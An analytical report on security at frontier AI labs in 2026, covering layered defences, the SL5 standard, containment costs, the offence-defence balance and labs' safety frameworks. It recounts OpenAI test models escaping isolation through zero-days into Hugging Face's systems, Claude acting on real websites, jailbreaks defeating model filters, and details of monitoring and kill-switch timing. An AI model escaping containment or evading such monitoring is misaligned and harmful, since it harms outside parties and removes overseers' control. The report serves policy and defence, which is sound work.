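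| Independent layers, 30% each | 1 in 11 | 1 in 123 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 10% each, plus a 1% chance of a flaw in a component that all layers share | 1 in 50 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 100 |
| 10% each on average, but one attacker in ten has a model that gets through each layer 70% of the time | 1 in 20 | 1 in 42 | 1 in 173 |

When layers of defence are independent, adding more is effective against better attackers. If models raised an attacker's chance of getting through each layer from 10% to 30%, a lab with four layers would need eight to be at least as safe as before.

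A shared component ruins this. Suppose all the layers run on Linux and the attacker has a 1% chance of holding a Linux flaw that opens every one of them. The chance of success is then

c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

where *c* is that 1%. It never falls below 1 in 100, however many layers the lab adds, so the lab should spend its money on a second operating system instead. The draft standard applies this idea to the links between a lab's sites. Each link needs two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one company's product doesn't expose the traffic.

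Using different products helps less when the same attacker can break all of them. A human team that was good at attacking browsers might have had nobody who could attack a network gateway, but Astra can exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. In the last row of the table, the other nine attackers get through each layer only 3.3% of the time, so the average success rate per layer is still 10%. Yet an attack on four layers is about 240 times as likely to succeed as it would be if the layers were independent, and nearly all the danger comes from the one attacker with the strong model. A lab can make its layers more independent by using different kinds of defence. Being good at software exploits gives a model no advantage against a locked door and only a limited one against a hardware cap.

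All these figures assume that a failed attempt ends the attack. If an attacker could stay in place and keep trying, getting through four layers with a 10% chance at each would take about 40 tries instead of 10,000 complete attempts. The higher figure depends on monitoring to detect each failure so that the attacker can be removed. In Irregular's tests, Astra was much weaker at evasion than at exploitation. If models become as good at evasion as they are at exploitation, layered defences could lose much of their value even if models get no better at finding flaws.

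Nobody has published measured failure rates for a lab's layers of defence. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which US intelligence and military agencies attack important AI systems using real zero-days, physical break-ins and deception of staff. Such exercises could provide rough estimates of these rates, and would also show which layers fail together.

### The SL5 Standard

Version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard came out in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues developed it with security staff from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre operators. It contains 43 controls in ten families, such as access control, staff security and supply chains. Most of the controls add requirements to entries in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls. The list is deliberately incomplete and concentrates on work that labs must start years ahead to have the option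 of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The task force behind the standard wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

Buildings are one reason to start early. Any machine with a network path to protected information must stand in a "red zone", a closed room with continuous walls, floor and ceiling and normally no windows. Spies can pick up data from the electromagnetic signals computers give off, so the room needs shielding and a filtered power supply, and nobody may use wireless devices in it. Builders should install as much of the shielding as they can during construction, because adding it to a running data centre would probably mean shutting down much of the centre.

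Chips take even longer to change. Their designers must add the security features before production begins, and developing those features takes years. A lab that asks for them only when it is ready to buy will have to wait for a later generation of chips.

Vetting staff also takes time, so a lab that began only when it needed SL5 would have almost nobody it could let into a red zone. The standard sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels and requires interviews with candidates for the top two and with their references. Only people at the highest level may enter a red zone without an escort, and they must go in pairs. The lab must screen them again every 13 months.

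A long lead time also makes it hard to know what to build. Over three years, the length of task that models can manage would grow about 23-fold if it doubled every 8 months, the slow estimate, and about 200-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months, the central one. Neither trend is reliable that far ahead, but a lab still can't sensibly design a building in 2026 around what models can do that year. This is another argument for protections that don't depend on the attacker's skill.

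### What containment cost OpenAI after July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got past their isolation through previously unknown flaws and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was running the models with reduced safeguards to measure their full abilities and had not told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI's response is the most detailed public record of what a lab gives up for tighter security.

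| When | What OpenAI did | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| July | Stopped frontier models' research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | A "significant number" of workloads still paused on 18 August |
| By 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks |
| By 18 August | Put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold | No end date given |
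| By August | Extended monitoring of models that use tools | Roughly 20% of the inference compute monitored |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| October | Announced that frontier training would have no live internet access | Not stated |

OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure. It had to examine each stopped workload separately before restarting it. It moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first, so other research waited longer.

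Only the monitoring overhead has been given as a percentage. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. This adds 20% to the computing power used for the inference (running a model, as opposed to training it) that OpenAI monitors, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. If a lab with a fixed number of chips monitored everything at this rate, its models would do about 17% less work. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, making up for the overhead would take about two months. The lab would face that delay only once if the overhead stayed at 20%, but the overhead could rise if checking stronger models takes stronger monitors that use more computing power.

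The September pause followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI still took about two and a half hours to stop the run. In August it had set a 30-minute limit for resolving its most serious alerts, after which staff were supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI now halts such runs automatically when monitoring detects an internet connection, and a central system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Over a fast link, 2 terabytes could be copied five times in two and a half hours, but only about 2% of that data could be copied once in 35 seconds.

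By late October, OpenAI had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models under the new rules, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The models now train on a stored copy of the web (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). OpenAI made this change because of the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and the security of the internet itself, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* made containment in sandboxed environments the main safeguard during research.

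Anthropic took a similar step in October 2026, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. A stored copy of the web is a poorer test of how a model behaves online, so both companies gave up some realism as well as some speed.

### What isolation does to research

Isolation protects a lab best before the company starts using the model. When OpenAI's staff start using a new model in their daily work, it leaves the research environment and can reach the internet and the company's messages, source code and internal systems. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI then relies less on isolation and more on filters, monitoring and the model's own training. A lab could keep the model isolated for longer, but it would lose much of the benefit of having built it.

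SL5 would slow research further. Nobody could write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave, because every program would first need testing and a signature. Researchers who study a model's inner workings often make a small change, look at the result and try again, so waiting even an hour at each step would slow them greatly. Thiergart and colleagues would reduce the delays by letting AI agents run experiments outside the enclave, in confined machines and without full human review of the code.

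The standard would most hinder training one model across several sites. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and any data transfer above the outbound limit has to be made on encrypted disks. The draft includes a speculative option, reinforcement learning in which sites exchange updates on disks once a day. Methods that need constant exchange between sites might become impossible. A lab whose largest model needed more power than one site could supply would have to choose between training that model and meeting the standard.

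Nevo argues that a lab that invests heavily in security falls behind competitors that don't, and that other people bear much of the harm from a theft. Both give the lab a reason to spend less on security than would be best for everyone.

### Whether any lab can keep out a leading state

RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024, and work published since then gives little reason to think any lab has reached it. Nevo wrote that no existing facility or security plan would allow full use of frontier AI while defending it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. He thinks a secure enough data centre is unlikely without US government support, and that full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. RAND's strongest attacker spends up to $1 billion on an operation, so the defender would pay at least ten or twenty times as much. The ratio looks less bad if the sites protect many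 models against many operations.

Time is also short. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, labs on their present course will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. A state would have the most to gain from a theft once that research is automated.

More money may not remove some of the obstacles. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has poisoned, and whether long-distance links can withstand attacks by a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. Depending on which of these prove impossible, a lab would have to work with the government on vetting, accept less outside data or keep each model in one place.

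So a lab can't currently promise to keep out every state. Meeting SL5 wouldn't justify that promise either, since SL5 requires only a plausible claim to stop such an operation. This evidence doesn't show that security against states is unattainable in principle. How secure a lab can be depends largely on how freely it wants to use its models. Locking the only copy of the weights in a vault would protect them very well but make them useless. A lab that needs to use its weights can still force a thief to take longer. With the outbound cap that stretched the copying to 290 days, a 1% chance of detection each day would leave the thief about a 5% chance of finishing unnoticed.

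## Whether better models help defenders or attackers more

If a lab can only slow down attackers from a leading state, it matters whether the next generation of models will make slowing them easier or harder. A model that can find flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for thieves to exploit. Researchers call the relative advantage between attackers and defenders the offence-defence balance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, describes how to steer this balance towards safety as an open question.

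### What favours defenders

Defenders have their best opportunity before release. If a company scans new code and fixes the flaws it finds before shipping, those flaws never reach users. Users don't have to install a patch, and attackers can't study one to find the flaw. Outsiders can't search the code at that stage unless it is open source or they have already broken in. After release, a company that keeps its source code private still knows more than an attacker who has only the finished program.

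One defender's work also protects many others. Suppose a thorough scan costs $100,000. A software company pays once and protects every customer who installs the fixes, while twenty groups of attackers who don't trust each other would each have to run their own scan, at a total cost of $2 million. This advantage shrinks when attackers trade exploits, as Hacking Team's Russian supplier did by selling one exploit to several buyers.

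Defenders may also get stronger models first, as large software companies did with Claude Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing. Mosk compared these companies with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese firms, the companies with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. Most of the fall was in flaws that attackers were already exploiting when the company disclosed them.

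However, the number of exploited flaws did not change. If a company discloses 2,800 flaws instead of 1,000 and attackers exploit 14 either way, the exploited share falls from 1.4% to 0.5% even though no attacks were prevented. Mosk thinks the pattern shows that the companies found flaws before attackers did. That may be right, but finding a flaw first hurts attackers only if they would have found it later. The result is better evidence against the fear that publishing so many more flaws would lead to more attacks. The data cover only a few months, however, and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules.

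### What favours attackers

A published fix shows an attacker where the flaw was, and Firefox's developers publish security fixes before the release that delivers them to users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee showed for Epoch AI that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. RAND assumes the same amount as the entire budget for an amateur operation.

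Firefox is close to the best case for defenders, because it downloads updates automatically and the user only has to restart it. Even so, the median gap between fix and release was 19 days for the patches in Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. Mozilla has since started releasing small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. Large organisations typically take many weeks or months to fix a flaw.

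Attackers can also tolerate more mistakes than defenders. An attacking agent can succeed by getting in once in ten tries, if nobody notices the failures, but a defending agent that got one fix in ten wrong would cause constant outages. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) describes 23 contests between attacking and defending AI agents. Defenders patched 54.3% of the vulnerabilities, while attackers gained a first foothold in 28.3% of cases. But when defenders also had to keep the service running and prevent every intrusion, their lead was no longer statistically significant. The paper calls this an equilibrium, but 23 contests are too few to rule out a sizeable advantage for either side.

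*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that AI agents will help attackers more, because tools that look for flaws are poor at predicting how an attack will unfold. It proposes that defenders run attacking agents against their own systems, much as OpenAI does with its isolation boundaries. This would help a defender decide which flaws to fix first, but an attacker would still need only one working attack chain.

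### Why more searching can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that the balance between attack and defence can depend on how much both sides spend. For example, a wall along half a border hardly slows an invader, who can walk round it, but twice the money buys a wall along the whole border. Earlier writers often described the balance as a fixed ratio, such as $3 of attack needed to overcome $1 of defence.

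They apply the idea to zero-days. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. If the attacker spends *A* units and the defender *D*, and both search at random, the attacker can expect to hold

zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share the defender has missed. For a program with 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results.

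| Effort on each side | Share the defender misses | Attacker's zero-days | Attacker's effort for one zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 75% | 19 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 | 2 |
| 75 | 25% | 19 | 4 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 | Impossible |

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so the attacker's collection grows almost as fast as the effort. At an effort of 10, the defender has removed only one of the attacker's ten flaws, which fits Rescorla's doubts about searching. Past the halfway point, most of the attacker's discoveries are worthless because the defender has found them too. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Better search tools have the same effect as more effort, so they too should help attackers first and defenders later.

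The last column shows that each additional flaw the defender finds makes a zero-day harder for attackers to obtain. Attackers gain in the first half of the table only because their own effort grows too.

The attacker's expected number of zero-days starts to fall once each side has found half the flaws, but a thief who needs only one exploit chain remains a threat long after that. If there are 100 flaws and both sides put in equal effort, the defender has to find 99 before the attacker can expect to hold fewer than one zero-day. Suppose a thief needs a zero-day in each of three programs with 10 flaws apiece, and both sides find 9 in each. The thief lacks a zero-day in a given program only if both sides missed the same flaw, which has a 10% chance. The thief therefore has a 90% chance of holding a zero-day in each program and a 73% chance of having a complete chain.

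If the thief can find only one flaw per program while the defender still finds 9, the thief's chance of success is 10% per program and 1 in 1,000 for the chain. A defender who searches much harder than the attacker, or with a much better model, can therefore be fairly safe without finding every flaw.

### What must hold for the turn to come

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern.

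| Condition | Meaning for software | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Gap exploitation | At low investment, the attacker finds flaws that the defender has missed | Yes |
| Local defence superiority | A flaw that the defender has found is useless to the attacker | Only once the fix is running |
| Defensive saturation | With enough investment, the defender finds nearly all flaws | Unknown for large programs |
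| Aggregative success | The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and has some success if it works at one | Yes, for attacks through software flaws |

The second condition is the easiest to check, and in 2026 it often fails. In the model, a flaw stops being a zero-day as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, open-source maintainers had released fixes for only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them by November, and attackers could still use the rest. For most organisations, *D* should count only the flaws whose fixes are installed, which puts them much lower in the table than counting every flaw their scans find.

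Saturation is harder to judge, because nobody knows *N* for a large program. In missile defence, saturation is impossible because a ship's interceptors can't form a solid wall around it without getting in each other's way. If each of 10 incoming missiles faces one interceptor that works 80% of the time, 2 get through on average, and with 100 on each side, 20 do. Software would behave similarly if new code kept adding flaws as fast as both sides got better at finding them. If *N* were always twice the effort on each side, half of the attacker's discoveries would be zero-days, and doubling both sides' effort would double the number of zero-days.

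Their formula also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that overlap between discoveries favours the defender, and expected automated tools' discoveries to overlap more than people's do. This could offset the attacker's early gains, so they called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. The limited evidence since then suggests that AI tools' discoveries overlap considerably, which helps defenders if they search first. How often they can search first depends on who gets which model and when.

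### How far open models trail closed ones

Attackers who can't get round the filters on closed models can download open-weight ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that these lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found in its own evaluation that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was similar to a closed model four months older. The newest estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks.

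| Open-weight models | Measured on | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Several, January to September 2025 | AISI's internal tests | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Attacks on whole networks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Epoch AI's index | 6 to 7 months |

The lag seems to be longer for whole attacks than for single skills. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI considers its network results weaker evidence because it has few ranges, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

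GLM-5.3 was stronger, but by how much depends on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's own score of 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Models had nearly solved CyberGym by then, so its scores could hardly distinguish them. GLM-5.3 trailed both models on ExploitBench, which requires models to build exploits. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result yet for an open model. Another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, performed significantly below the newest closed models in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

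In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) put GLM-5.3 in the same class as Mythos Preview. They wrote that Project Glasswing had given defenders a head start before attackers had such models, but that "those models have now arrived." Barry's estimate of six or seven months is less alarming, because counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview came out. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had warned of this outcome, so it may be inclined to conclude that it has happened. But both assessments can be right if GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits, as it did for Firefox, without matching Mythos Preview's average scores.

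If open models take as long to match GPT-6 Astra, they will do so in March or April 2027, late in the range that AISI's figures imply. AISI cautions that its measured lag doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce jumps as large as those of April 2026.

Open models are also cheaper, which partly makes up for their lower ability. At advertised prices, a full-length run on one of the institute's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could make about 12 attempts with Opus or 840 with V4-Pro. More attempts won't help if V4-Pro can't get past a certain step, but it might do more damage than the expensive models against many badly defended targets.

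### When filters stop the defender

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff turned to closed models for help with the investigation. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the staff had to submit large numbers of real attack commands and exploits for analysis, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, while the attacking models had been running with reduced refusals.

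This is a single, unusual case. Anthropic and OpenAI offer less restricted models to vetted security professionals, so a company can arrange access in advance. Arranging it during an attack is much harder. A company can avoid the problem by keeping an open model ready on its own servers, which also keeps its data private. *Certifying Ghosts* reports that a small model of this kind matched a frontier model's defensive results and, in one complex scenario, detected the attacker ten times faster.

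Filters also hinder attackers. In Wang and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's default filters stopped GPT-5.5 from making any progress on exploits. GLM-5.3 is much easier to misuse. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude.

A filter on a closed model denies attackers only the abilities they can't get from an open one. Those abilities are substantial when open models are ten months behind. If the gap narrows, the filter prevents less harm but blocks just as many legitimate requests. This is a reason to loosen the rules for verified defenders and for older closed models whose abilities are freely available, but not to remove filters from the strongest models, where the gap is largest.

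### Lambert's reconsideration of open models

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has argued that people exaggerated the danger. In early autumn 2026 he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. He thought this would have accelerated existing trends and led to more security incidents, but not caused a sudden jump in risk. As evidence he pointed to GLM-5.3, which he considered equally capable. Its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little sign of unusual harm.

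A rush of critical disclosures known as Black October followed. On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He now expected an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry works with software, and no longer thought "fine" was the right word for that. He also gave more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability, though he still objected to predictions such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

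Lambert has two main reasons for staying calm. First, finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. Someone using GLM-5.3's Firefox exploit would still have to get victims to visit the right web page. Second, the people who respond to incidents were under strain but still responding, which he takes as a sign that the system works. He also thinks open models provide some balance between attack and defence, and Hugging Face's experience supports that view.

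The first reason, however, will matter less as models learn to carry out the remaining steps. A quiet month is also weak evidence, because spies try to keep a theft secret and criminals need time to build an operation around a new tool. Lambert is probably right that society can absorb a wave of attacks by patching and rebuilding, but a lab can't undo the theft of its weights by patching the flaw afterwards.

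### A software vendor, an ordinary organisation and an AI lab

The advantages on each side fall very unevenly among defenders.

| | Large software vendor | Ordinary organisation | AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available model | Some closed models before release | Public models with filters, or open ones | Its own models before anyone else, without filters |
| Control over fixes | Full control of its own products | Waits for suppliers | Full control of its own code only |
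| Typical attackers | All kinds | Mostly criminals | Criminals, leading states and possibly its own models |
| Main weakness | Customers install fixes late | Old systems and few specialists | Code that changes fast and agents with access |

A large vendor probably gains the most from better models. It can scan its own code before release, fix it, and spread the cost over millions of customers. Mosk's results fit this, but he measured only the dates on which vendors released fixes. Customers who install fixes late may be worse off than before, because attackers can learn about more flaws from the fixes.

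The next few years look worse for ordinary organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) highlights "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old systems on small budgets. They face attackers with AI but can't use AI defences, which are still unreliable and hard to fit safely into a working system. They could also lose access to a model if a foreign government restricts its export. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier models changes the risks for every organisation.

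One encouraging sign for customers of smaller suppliers is that many independent bounty hunters, who had no access to Mythos Preview, moved to software it had not searched. According to Mosk, a researcher who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. The smaller suppliers got more help from people because the large vendors were relying on AI, but their customers benefit only if the suppliers can handle the reports.

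An AI lab has the vendor's advantages, and it can also search its systems with a model nobody outside has and pay for far more computing than a criminal group can. If open models are 6 to 7 months behind and the length of task that models can manage doubles every 4.7 months, closed models can handle tasks about two and a half times as long as open models can. The lab's unreleased models add to that lead. A state's lead or lag is harder to estimate, because the state may have its own unreleased models or early access to those of a company it controls.

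A lab like OpenAI has better models than almost any outside attacker, but it has no head start against its own newest model. It can't use that model to scan its software before running the model, because scanning requires running it. So when the model first executes code, only weaker models have searched the systems around it. In the July incident, OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet access and could only fetch software packages through an internal server. Willison, citing OpenAI's account, writes that the models found a zero-day in that server's software, gained higher privileges and moved through the research network until they reached a machine with internet access.

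A lab's research code also changes constantly, which keeps introducing new flaws, so better models may never come to favour defenders there. But they can come to favour defenders in individual programs. A lab could realistically find and fix every flaw in a small, rarely changed gateway in front of the weight servers, and it can have each new model search the gateway again. In the earlier example, a thief with zero-days in two of the three programs still fails if the lab has found and fixed every flaw in the third and no other route bypasses it.

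## What this implies for when a lab may train or release a model

A lab's newest model always runs first on systems that only weaker models have searched for vulnerabilities. The lab therefore has to judge whether its defences are good enough before that model has tested them. It faces this judgement when it trains the model, when its staff start using it, and when it gives outsiders access. Different failures matter most at each step, so a lab that checks its security only before release will be too late to prevent some of them.

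### What can go wrong at each step

Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text and takes no actions, so the main danger is that someone steals the weights or tampers with the data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, often by writing and running code, and learns from the results. From then on it can attack the machines it runs on. Models can also attack systems during testing, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face. The worst failure at this stage is for the model to break out of containment, because nobody yet knows everything it can do and the lab may be running it with reduced safeguards.

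Once staff use a model for their work, isolation protects the lab much less. The biggest worry then is that the model, or an employee using it without filters, abuses access the lab has granted.

After release, anyone with an account can try to use the model to attack other people's software, including the lab's, and the lab depends on its filters to stop them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. One of these jailbreaks got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

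Thieves can take a model's weights before or after its release. Keeping a model from the public prevents customers from jailbreaking it but doesn't stop theft, so an unreleased model's weights need the same protection as a released one's. A lab also can't recall stolen weights the way it can repair a filter or withdraw a public model.

Since November 2026, OpenAI has organised its safeguards around similar steps. It relies on sandboxes during research, on alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and on protection against misuse after release.

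### What the three labs' own rules require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cyber ability. A model is High if it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that attackers could use in practice. It is Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model, and stronger security controls while it develops one. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

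Anthropic once had a similar rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's scaling policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of ability. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. None of the policy's four capability thresholds is for cyber ability: two are for chemical and biological weapons, one is for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one is for automated research. For the more dangerous thresholds, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

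Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) defines a single capability level for cyber. A model reaches it if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". For such a model, Google DeepMind recommends "Security level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded non-state groups.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
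|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber thresholds | High and Critical | None | One |
| During training | Security controls at High, more safeguards at Critical | No cyber rule | Weight security only |
| Before internal use | At High, safeguards against misalignment if use is large-scale | No cyber rule | No misuse safeguards required |
| Before release | At High, safeguards against misuse | No cyber rule | Remaining risk judged acceptable |
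| Weight security for a model with strong cyber ability | OpenAI's own "High standard" | Not tied to cyber ability | SL2+ |
| Highest RAND level named | None | SL4, for the industry | SL4, if the whole field adopts it |

Google DeepMind stops at SL2+ on the grounds that defenders can automate too and society can adapt, so stricter security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. Here it considers what a thief could do with a stolen model, but not that such models also make the theft itself easier, or that automated defence helps only where people install the fixes.

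The companies also judge their own compliance. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, but the leadership can reject its advice. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision in most cases. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises the company's rules for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

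In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses compliance with laws in California and the European Union and keeps the company's 2025 Preparedness Framework as its foundation. The new document mainly concerns models already released, but it also covers some internal use, where a model might get round human oversight. In August, OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, as something to work towards.

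### How labs applied the rules in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic decided to give Claude Mythos Preview only to Project Glasswing's partners. The decision did not follow from a cyber threshold, and nothing in the threshold table of the company's July policy would have required it. Anthropic was more cautious than its own rules required, which the policy allows.

OpenAI restricted its work on Astra because of a capability threshold. After a few days of internal evaluations in early August, the company concluded overnight that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It tightened isolation and the protection of the weights, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new controls. Eleven days later, the company disclosed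 a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

Whether that satisfied the rule to "halt further development" depends on how one reads the rule. Fortune describes the framework as a commitment to pause once a model reaches Critical, but the halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, which could mean writing a standard or meeting it. OpenAI stopped the work that fell short and continued the rest. That is a sensible way to run a lab, but probably less than a reader in 2025 would have expected from the word "halt".

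The more serious weakness is that OpenAI had no published standard for a Critical model when it needed one. It had prepared earlier for High, and its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* describes planning as though each new model could reach that level. But the company was still defining and introducing stronger controls for Critical weeks after it had the model.

Astra also reached Critical, the highest cyber threshold in OpenAI's framework, so a successor ten times as capable would get the same label and trigger no new requirements. Google DeepMind's framework has only one cyber level, so it also lacks a higher threshold for more capable models.

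Governments may also intervene. In an opinion piece, Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks. They qualify the claim with "reportedly" in one passage, and they don't give the legal basis or say how long the shutdown lasted. Anthropic later opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which is consistent with their account but doesn't confirm it. If the account is right, one narrow filter failure was enough for the government to shut down access to a released model.

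On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and would hold back general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. In August, however, Anthropic had said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

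### Giving defenders the model first

Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to estimate how long such a head start should be. In the game, a lab chooses how many weeks defenders have a new model before attackers get it. An attacker and a defender then race over a few flaws for 48 weeks. The attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it.

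Each attempt at a step takes a week and succeeds with a probability *p* that depends on the AI model. The average time to complete a series of steps is therefore

weeks = 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + …

If an attacker and a defender get Mythos Preview at the same time, the attacker usually finishes first. In any week, the attacker has a 31% chance of finding a flaw and, after finding it, a 26% chance of building the exploit, so both steps together take 7.1 weeks on average. The defender's weekly chances are 31% for finding the flaw, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing it. With one more week to ship the patch, the defender takes 10.2 weeks on average.

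The table applies these figures to one flaw. During the head start, the attacker uses the older Claude Opus 4.6.

| Lab's choice | Average weeks until an exploit | Average weeks until a patch ships |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone at once | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Head start of 4 weeks | 8.4 | 10.2 |
| Head start of 12 weeks | 10.4 | 10.2 |
| Head start of 24 weeks | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Release to nobody | 11.7 | 13.2 |

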